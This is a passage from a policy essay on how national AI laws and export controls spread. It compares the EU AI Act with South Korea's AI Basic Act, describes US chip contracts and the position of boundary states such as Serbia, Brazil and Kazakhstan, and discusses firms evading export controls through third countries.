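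Some of the filtering also happens outside the model, so it doesn't apply when a user downloads the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how much less willing nineteen models were to help with claims critical of China than with other political claims. Ten showed a drop of less than 10 percentage points. The largest drop it reports was 64 points, for Kimi K3. But Kimi's provider, Moonshot, had blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before they reached the model, and anyone running the weights on another company's servers would avoid that filter. Users can also retrain a model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it said no longer censored its answers.

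This is partly the mechanism Bradford described. A Chinese developer trains a model to satisfy Chinese law, finds it cheaper to release that model everywhere than to train another, and so exports some of the law's effects. Siegmann and Anderljung had foreseen that Chinese exports might do this. So far, the exports have spread limits on political speech that are built into the products. None of these studies shows that a country using Chinese models then adopted Chinese AI law, or that the models spread safety rules.

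### Rules in American contracts

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because Congress would not pass stricter rules than the EU. The United States had instead tried to influence other countries' data rules mainly through trade agreements. For AI, it can also attach conditions to the technology it sells.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages of chips, data centres, cloud services, models, applications and security measures. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can use loans and diplomacy to support the ones it selects. The companies must comply with American export controls and rules about end users.

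Suppose a health ministry buys a package of American chips, cloud services and an AI model for its hospitals. The export licence may limit who can use the chips, and the cloud company may require checks on customers and record their activity. The model developer's usage policy forbids other uses, such as help with weapons. The ministry accepts these three sets of American rules by signing contracts, without a vote in parliament. If it later writes national rules for public-sector AI, it will probably avoid conflicts with those contracts.

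Companies can add conditions of their own. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from China and certain other countries, even if they operate elsewhere. Governments also agree to such terms, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted security standards in return for Nvidia chips. The UAE deal fits the evidence for coercion better than anything the EU has done with the AI Act, because Washington wanted particular rules, controlled something the buyer needed, and got the buyer to agree to them in exchange.

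Rules spread quickly through contracts, but they may not last. A company can change its usage policy without consulting its foreign customers, and a new US administration can change export licences, as the Trump administration did when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. Most of the US government's conditions are meant to keep technology away from China, so they do little to protect a patient from a faulty AI diagnosis. A country that wants such protection still needs its own law.

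### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a good test of these theories because it trades heavily with the United States, China and the EU and has a strong technology industry of its own. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's law came into force. The South Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. The two laws share much of their structure but differ in how strict they are:

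| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with the most duties | "High-risk" uses, including hiring, credit, schools, infrastructure, policing, courts and asylum | "High-impact" uses, including hiring, loans, schools, energy, water, health care and criminal investigation |
| Duties for those uses | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale | Risk management, documentation and human oversight, but no general assessment before sale |
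| Notices and labels | Required for chatbots and deepfakes | Required for generative AI and deepfakes |
| Banned uses | Several, including social scoring | None |
| Largest models | Extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations of training | Safety duties from 10^26 operations |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Help for industry | A small part of the law | A large part of the law |

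Both laws apply to foreign companies that serve the domestic market, and South Korea requires large ones to appoint a local representative. But the fines differ greatly. South Korea's fine of 30 million won is trivial for a large American developer, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

The bill's history suggests that South Korea borrowed European ideas for legislation it had already begun. Members of the National Assembly introduced the first AI bills in 2020, before the European Commission published its proposal in April 2021. These early bills focused on promoting the industry. In 2023 a subcommittee approved a version that included duties for "high-risk" AI, the EU's term. It also included the principle that developers could release products first and face regulation later. The National Human Rights Commission and civil society groups objected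 to that principle, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the final law. It removed the "release first" principle and changed "high-risk" to "high-impact". Civil society groups had asked for a list of banned uses, but the law did not include one. Its stated aims are to protect people's rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness.

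Learning from results is the easiest of the four mechanisms to rule out, because the EU's high-risk duties had not begun to apply when South Korea passed its law, so there were no results to study. South Korea's duties came into force almost two years before the EU's are now due. Legislators could still learn from the EU's drafting, such as its list of sensitive uses. The law's emphasis on industry and its low fines fit competition better, since South Korea wants to remain attractive to developers. The government later set a threshold of 10^26 operations by decree, which is ten times the EU's and matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so South Korean officials were apparently looking at US rules as well as the EU's.

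Bradford attributes the de jure effect to companies that lobby for EU rules at home once they have paid to comply with them in Europe. Such lobbying does not seem to have mattered much here. No company had yet paid to comply with the high-risk rules, and South Korean technology companies mostly asked for lighter duties. If companies do lobby this way, they are more likely to do so after 2027.

South Korea's AI law shares the EU's categories but gives companies much less reason to obey it. Counting how many countries have a "high-risk" category would therefore exaggerate the Brussels effect. South Korea alone cannot show how the EU's rules spread in general, since Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Brazil and Serbia have each passed or drafted AI laws under different pressures.

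### Consumer products and the most advanced models

Bradford's theory applies well to rules for consumer products. A company can reach European consumers only by selling in Europe, a regulator can buy the product and test it, and compliance can improve the company's reputation elsewhere. Medical software is a likely candidate because its makers already follow detailed safety rules in many countries.

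Rules for the most advanced models are harder to spread through markets. The AI Act applies when a company puts a model on the European market or uses it there. It exempts military uses, as well as research and development before that point. If an American developer trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside its own laboratories in the United States, the EU has no sale on which to impose conditions. An accident with the model, or its theft, could still affect Europe.

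Complying with a limit on a model's capabilities could also make a developer lose its lead, whereas labeling a chatbot outside Europe costs its maker little. Developers can avoid some of that disadvantage by following the European rule only in Europe. If a rule required six months of testing before release, a company could release the model in the United States immediately and in Europe six months later. The rule would then delay access for European customers without reducing the risk from the American release.

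Some developers might also leave the European market. Developers in China and the United States could continue training without European customers if they thought the gains would be large enough, and a limit on training fails if one capable developer ignores it.

European rules could influence how developers test advanced models. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, and a developer that tests its model to meet European rules will already know the results when it releases the model elsewhere. If testing showed that the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the developer would struggle to justify releasing it unchanged in other countries, particularly if the result became public.

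## Countries between the blocs

A boundary state, which deals with more than one bloc, can take its AI law from one, its chips from another and its training programmes from a third. Serbia, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Brazil have all signed the WAICO agreement. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belong to Pax Silica, and so does Kazakhstan. In early December 2026 the six compared as follows:

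| State | Chips and cloud | Coalition | AI law and its closest model | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | State supercomputer with Nvidia chips; Huawei cameras in Belgrade | WAICO | Close to the EU's; only a working version in October | A planned agency under the government |
| Kazakhstan | State supercomputer with Nvidia chips | WAICO and Pax Silica | Partly the EU's; in force since January 2026 | The AI ministry |
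| Vietnam | Nvidia chips, partly in data centres of local firms such as FPT | WAICO | Partly the EU's; in force since March 2026 | The science and technology ministry |
| Brazil | Mostly American chips and cloud companies | WAICO | Partly the EU's; passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber of Deputies | The data protection authority would coordinate |
| Singapore | American chips; American and Chinese cloud companies | Pax Silica | No general AI law; voluntary guidelines | Regulators of each industry, under existing laws |
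| UAE | American chips; Huawei equipment in mobile networks | Pax Silica | No general AI law; American conditions attached to chips | The US Commerce Department, for the chips |

All six rely on American chips, whichever coalition they have joined. Coalition membership also does little to predict their laws. The four WAICO members have all used the EU's idea of sorting AI systems by risk, and none has simply copied Chinese law. Kazakhstan's law bans some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring. Yet five months after that law took effect, the government signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which commits countries to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

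The AI laws of Kazakhstan and Vietnam are too new to judge by their results. In Vietnam, companies whose systems were already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. In both countries, the ministry that enforces the law is also responsible for attracting AI investment, so it may hesitate to fine the companies it has tried to attract.

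### Serbia copies the European text

Serbia comes closest to adopting one bloc's model whole. Irena Đorđević Šušić of NALED, a Serbian business association, describes the country's planned AI law, which the government will send to the EU for approval, as a mirror image of the EU's AI Act (*NALED*, 2026). The law would create a register of high-risk systems and require that a person be able to stop such a system at any moment, according to Pančevac's *Podrška inovaciji i zaštiti građana* (2026). The same report says that matching the EU's rules matters most to Serbian companies that sell there.

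The government also has a more direct reason to pass an AI law. Serbia has to do so by the end of 2026 to draw on the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, according to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*. Under the plan, Serbia can receive €1.58 billion in grants and cheap loans between 2024 and 2027, which the EU pays twice a year depending on progress with reforms. Alpha TV's *Σερβία* reports that EU officials threatened to withhold money after Serbia's parliament passed laws that Brussels thought weakened the courts. The government then ordered that no bill should reach parliament until the ministry for European integration had approved it. Researchers who study how policies spread call this kind of pressure coercion, though here Brussels applies it through rewards to a country that has asked to join the EU.

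In early October, with elections approaching, Serbia's government still had only a working version of its AI law. Ana Toskić Cvetinović of the campaign group Partners Serbia told Vreme that the text is almost a copy of the EU's but leaves out what Serbia needs most. The government would appoint the director of the new AI agency and approve its budget. The draft drops the role that the EU's law gives academics and civil society groups in monitoring AI. It also lacks some safeguards for sensitive data, such as health records.

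A law copied faithfully from elsewhere can have a different effect, as Toskić Cvetinović's complaint about defence shows. The AI Act exempts military uses because EU members make their own defence policy and can regulate such uses themselves. The working version of Serbia's law copies the exemption, but Serbia has no other level of government to regulate them. She considers this serious because the country is developing a military industry, including a drone factory with an Israeli partner.

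Serbia's experience with surveillance cameras in Belgrade suggests that an independent regulator matters more than the wording of the rules. The police bought the cameras, which can support facial recognition, from Huawei. In 2019 Serbia's data protection commissioner, who applies a law modelled on the GDPR, found the interior ministry's assessment of the system inadequate. After public criticism, the government later withdrew two bills that would have authorised biometric surveillance. The AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police and normally requires approval from a court or an independent authority. If Serbia copied that rule but let an agency under the government give the approval, the government would control both the police and the body that authorises their use of the technology.

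The EU can make Serbia pass a law more easily than it can make the responsible agency enforce it. The European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law, but it has no such power over a candidate country such as Serbia. It can withhold a payment, but that is a clumsy way to respond to a single bad decision about a camera system.

### A Chinese-owned data centre in Brazil

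Brazil's position is more mixed. It co-founded WAICO, depends on American technology and has an AI bill that resembles the EU's AI Act in places. The bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would sort systems by risk and ban those with "excessive" risk. According to Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024), developers of generative and general-purpose systems would have to assess the risk before release, while others could do so voluntarily and might get faster approval in return. The bill goes further than the AI Act on copyright. The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reports that developers would have to pay for protected works they use in training.

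The Chamber of Deputies has made little progress. Its speaker, Hugo Motta, expected the committee's report on 9 June 2026, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*, but it had not appeared by 5 November. Any change would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the bill would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if it became law and was published in March 2027, most of developers' duties would not begin until March 2029.

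In December 2025 TikTok announced that Brazilian partners would build a large data centre for it at Pecém, a port in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. If the centre used advanced Nvidia chips, American, Chinese and Brazilian rules could all apply to it.

The supplier would have the first duty, which is to get the licence that the American chip rule of November 2026 requires for exporting such chips to Brazil. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation calls Brazil "the outlier" among the five countries named, though he thinks its lax rules on disclosing who runs a company may explain its inclusion (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). The exemption for American companies would not help a Brazilian operator with a Chinese customer.

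The rule's worldwide limit on computing power for Chinese companies would also apply to ByteDance, but the exemption for recommender software could cover TikTok's video feed. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone using the exemption must report the Chinese company's name, the computing power it receives and the checks they made. The exemption ends if the system also generates text, images or video. If TikTok began generating video on the same chips, the Brazilian operator would need American permission for a change it might not be able to detect.

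The operator could also face conflicting orders. American suppliers must obtain its records of who its customers are and who owns them, and the US government treats a refusal as a sign that the chips are meant for a forbidden use. If China applied its decrees against following American law, it could punish the operator for handing over ByteDance's details, but the operator could lose its chip supply if it withheld them.

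Brazil's regulator would have the least influence over AI safety. The country has a data protection law and, since March 2026, a law protecting children online, but no AI law in force. At the request of opposition members, senators removed social media algorithms from the AI bill's list of high-risk systems, so social media video feeds would escape the bill's strictest duties as well as the main American restriction. The data protection authority would coordinate enforcement, according to Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara*. But the Senate text authorises the new supervisory system without creating it, because only the president may create such bodies.

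A general-purpose model trained at Pecém would get more attention. American officials would want to know who was training it. If the bill passed, Brazilian officials would want to know how risky it was, but neither government would have to share its findings with the other.

### Keeping options open

Singapore has chosen not to pass a general AI law. It publishes voluntary guidelines and testing tools, and leaves banks, hospitals and other users to their existing regulators. This lets it revise its approach quickly, adapt its tests to American, European or Chinese methods, and spare its industry sudden new costs. But companies can ignore the guidelines, and a customer harmed by an AI system has to rely on laws written for other purposes.

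Neither flexibility nor loyalty protected Singapore's access to chips. The country helped found Pax Silica, yet the November rule treats it the same as Brazil. According to Legal 500, American officials will decide on licences case by case, considering how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement. Singapore can therefore improve its chances of getting a licence by policing the chip trade, but not by passing a stricter AI safety law.

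Kazakhstan has hedged by joining both the American and Chinese AI coalitions, three weeks apart. At the Shanghai conference that followed the WAICO signing, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," he said. The commentary concludes that Kazakhstan needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules.

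Kazakhstan hopes its membership of Pax Silica will bring investment in data centres, mineral processing, chips and batteries, as well as engineering courses developed with Stanford University, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. In return, Kazakhstan can offer minerals, energy and a trade route across the Caspian Sea that avoids Russia. Its membership of WAICO offers training, joint research and help in finding suppliers. Joining both groups fits the foreign policy Kazakhstan has followed since independence, which is to balance Russia, China and the West.

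Such a hedge makes sense only while the risk of punishment is low. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 10 to a government and WAICO is worth 3, and that Washington will expel a government that joins both with probability p. Joining both is then worth 13 − 10p, which is more than 10 only if p is below 30%. For a government that values Pax Silica at 30, the limit falls to 10%. This may help explain why Singapore, whose economy depends far more on American technology companies, has stayed out of WAICO. The draft letter against double membership, reported by Reuters, raises p for every government. According to Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, Kazakhstan is reportedly being asked to choose, but in October RUSI still counted it in both.

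The UAE had to reduce its ties to China earlier. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and it had begun removing Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the UAE reached a chip deal with Washington in 2025. The country's access to chips still depends on its relations with the United States. Washington relaxed its chip controls in July 2026 after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline carried by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Licences were still required in November.

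Gulf and Asian partners that chose American hardware could still use Chinese models. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and served on chips from the American company Cerebras. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme released a Qwen-based version of its language model for South-East Asia. Both projects could build on Qwen because Alibaba had published its weights.

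### Brokers or customers?

Besides protecting themselves, boundary states might help the blocs find common rules, because they have officials in rival organisations and their companies must satisfy several sets of rules. *Pragmatic Pluralism* (Turobov, 2026) supports the idea that these states have a position of their own. It examines 327 policy documents issued from 2015 to 2024 by APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. It concludes that the "global majority", the non-Western countries where most of the world's people live, are refusing to choose between the great powers and are building a third path.

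The documents are weak evidence of how these countries will act now. They date from before Pax Silica or WAICO existed, when countries could refuse to choose a side without consequence. The United States and China also belong to APEC and the G20, so texts from those bodies cannot show what smaller states would have written on their own.

Schoemaker (2026) takes a darker view in *The Politics of Inevitability*, an essay for the Geneva Graduate Institute. Within two weeks in July 2026, governments faced several competing offers. The UN held its first Global Dialogue. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American standards body to check advanced models before release. Xi then presented China's organisation in Shanghai, and Pax Silica was already in place. Schoemaker worries less about any one offer than about the impression that governments can only choose between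 them. Europe has ASML and a large market as leverage, but a poorer state is asked to accept "this patron or that one".

The essay proposes that states pool their resources. In November 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, set up an Africa AI Council to build on a $60 billion fund announced earlier that year. Its members could buy computing power and models together in bulk, and suppliers would have to take their needs more seriously. But Schoemaker admits that far more money has been announced than paid out. Even the full $60 billion would be about a fifth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone.

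Whether pooling can work also depends on the technology. If published models stay nearly as capable as the best ones, an African alliance could adapt them and would mainly need chips to run them. If the leading companies move well ahead and keep their models closed, the alliance would again have to choose a patron. Governments could also stop the alliance from using published models. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, as Singh reports, and China has considered limiting foreign access to some of its own.

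Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, suggest that developing countries had few options long before the blocs formed. They describe a cycle in which poor schooling, weak infrastructure and little access to decision-making keep countries dependent, while Western governments and companies shape the rules. On this view, a developing country that joins WAICO was already dependent, and joining may have given it a second supplier and a vote in a council.

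The six cases support Schoemaker on hardware and Turobov on law. None of the six governments has found a substitute for American chips, but their laws vary widely, and Brazil has continued to regulate under pressure. In July 2026 the United States announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry into Brazil's digital trade and electronic payments. Twenty Republican members of Congress then asked for trade talks to include a Brazilian bill on competition between large digital platforms, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026). On 3 December the Chamber of Deputies passed the bill by 311 votes to 160 (The Rio Times, *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules*, 2026). The Senate still has to vote. A large market like Brazil's can also resist a tariff better than a small one.

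American chip policy does not follow coalition membership closely either. The rule restricts rented computing power for companies from at least eight of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists, including China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba, but not for companies from Serbia, Kazakhstan or Vietnam. The five countries that now need export licences include three WAICO members (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) but also Singapore. The list seems to reflect the routes chips take to China more than coalition membership. That would change if Washington sent the draft letter and acted on it.

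No boundary state has yet brokered a rule that both great powers accept. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the incident channel both came out of direct talks between Washington and Beijing. The nearest success is the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities for AI safety that scientists from American and Chinese institutions drew up at a conference in Singapore. It does not bind any government, but it shows that a trusted host can bring the right people together. Serbia could try something similar. In 2024 it hosted the summit of the Global Partnership on AI, a body linked to the OECD's AI principles, and SESEC describes WAICO as that partnership's counterpart for developing countries.

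Kazakhstan could broker a shared definition of a serious incident, because both sides need one and would give up little by agreeing to it. Its officials could take the same draft to meetings of Pax Silica and WAICO and report back on the objections. They could not broker a limit on training runs, because Kazakhstan has nothing to offer either power in exchange for accepting one. Even this modest role requires each power to let Kazakhstan keep its contacts with the other. If a policy forced Kazakhstan to leave one coalition, no government would be able to speak in both.

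### Third countries as a way round the rules

Companies already use boundary states to get round export controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. Critics have faulted American officials for not blacklisting Megaspeed on suspicion of helping to divert chips to China, which the company denies. Shortly before the November rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the restrictions arrived.

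Kimi K3 is the clearest example of an advanced model developed this way. Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained it on servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which China cannot legally import. Moonshot then published the weights for anyone to download, and the model now runs all over the world. If the White House is right, the new rule might have stopped the training because of who the customer was, but it would not have required anyone to test the model.

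There is no comparable evidence of a developer moving to a boundary state to escape a safety rule. One reason is that developers would gain little by moving. Neither the United States nor China limits the size of training runs, and a company that moved from Paris to Belgrade would still have to follow the AI Act to sell in France. The move would help only if the company wanted to develop and use a dangerous system without selling it in the EU.

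A binding limit on training would give small countries a much stronger incentive to host developers who want to exceed it. Suppose such a developer offers a small country data-centre business worth 5 units. The expected damage to the world is 30 units, but only 1 would fall on the host. A government that considers only its own citizens would accept. A large power offered the same deal might bear 10 units of the damage and refuse. Small countries may therefore be more tempted than great powers, even if their governments are no less responsible.

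The American chip rule offers a partial remedy because it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. A safety agreement could likewise count computing power against the country of the developer's parent, wherever the chips are. Developers could not easily evade such a rule by splitting a training run between data centres, because the centres would have to be linked and the American limit applies to linked centres together. But a company founded in the host country, with no American or Chinese parent, would be subject only to local law. If rules on company ownership are loose, as Fedasiuk suspects they are in Brazil, such a company would be hard to distinguish from a front.

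The United States has tried to make host countries cooperate. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status. Even before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose how many graphics processors they import and how much power they use, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia would collect these figures to track chips, but inspectors would need the same figures to check a limit on training. If the United States and China ever agreed on such a limit, they would have to persuade Malaysia to share the figures with both of them.
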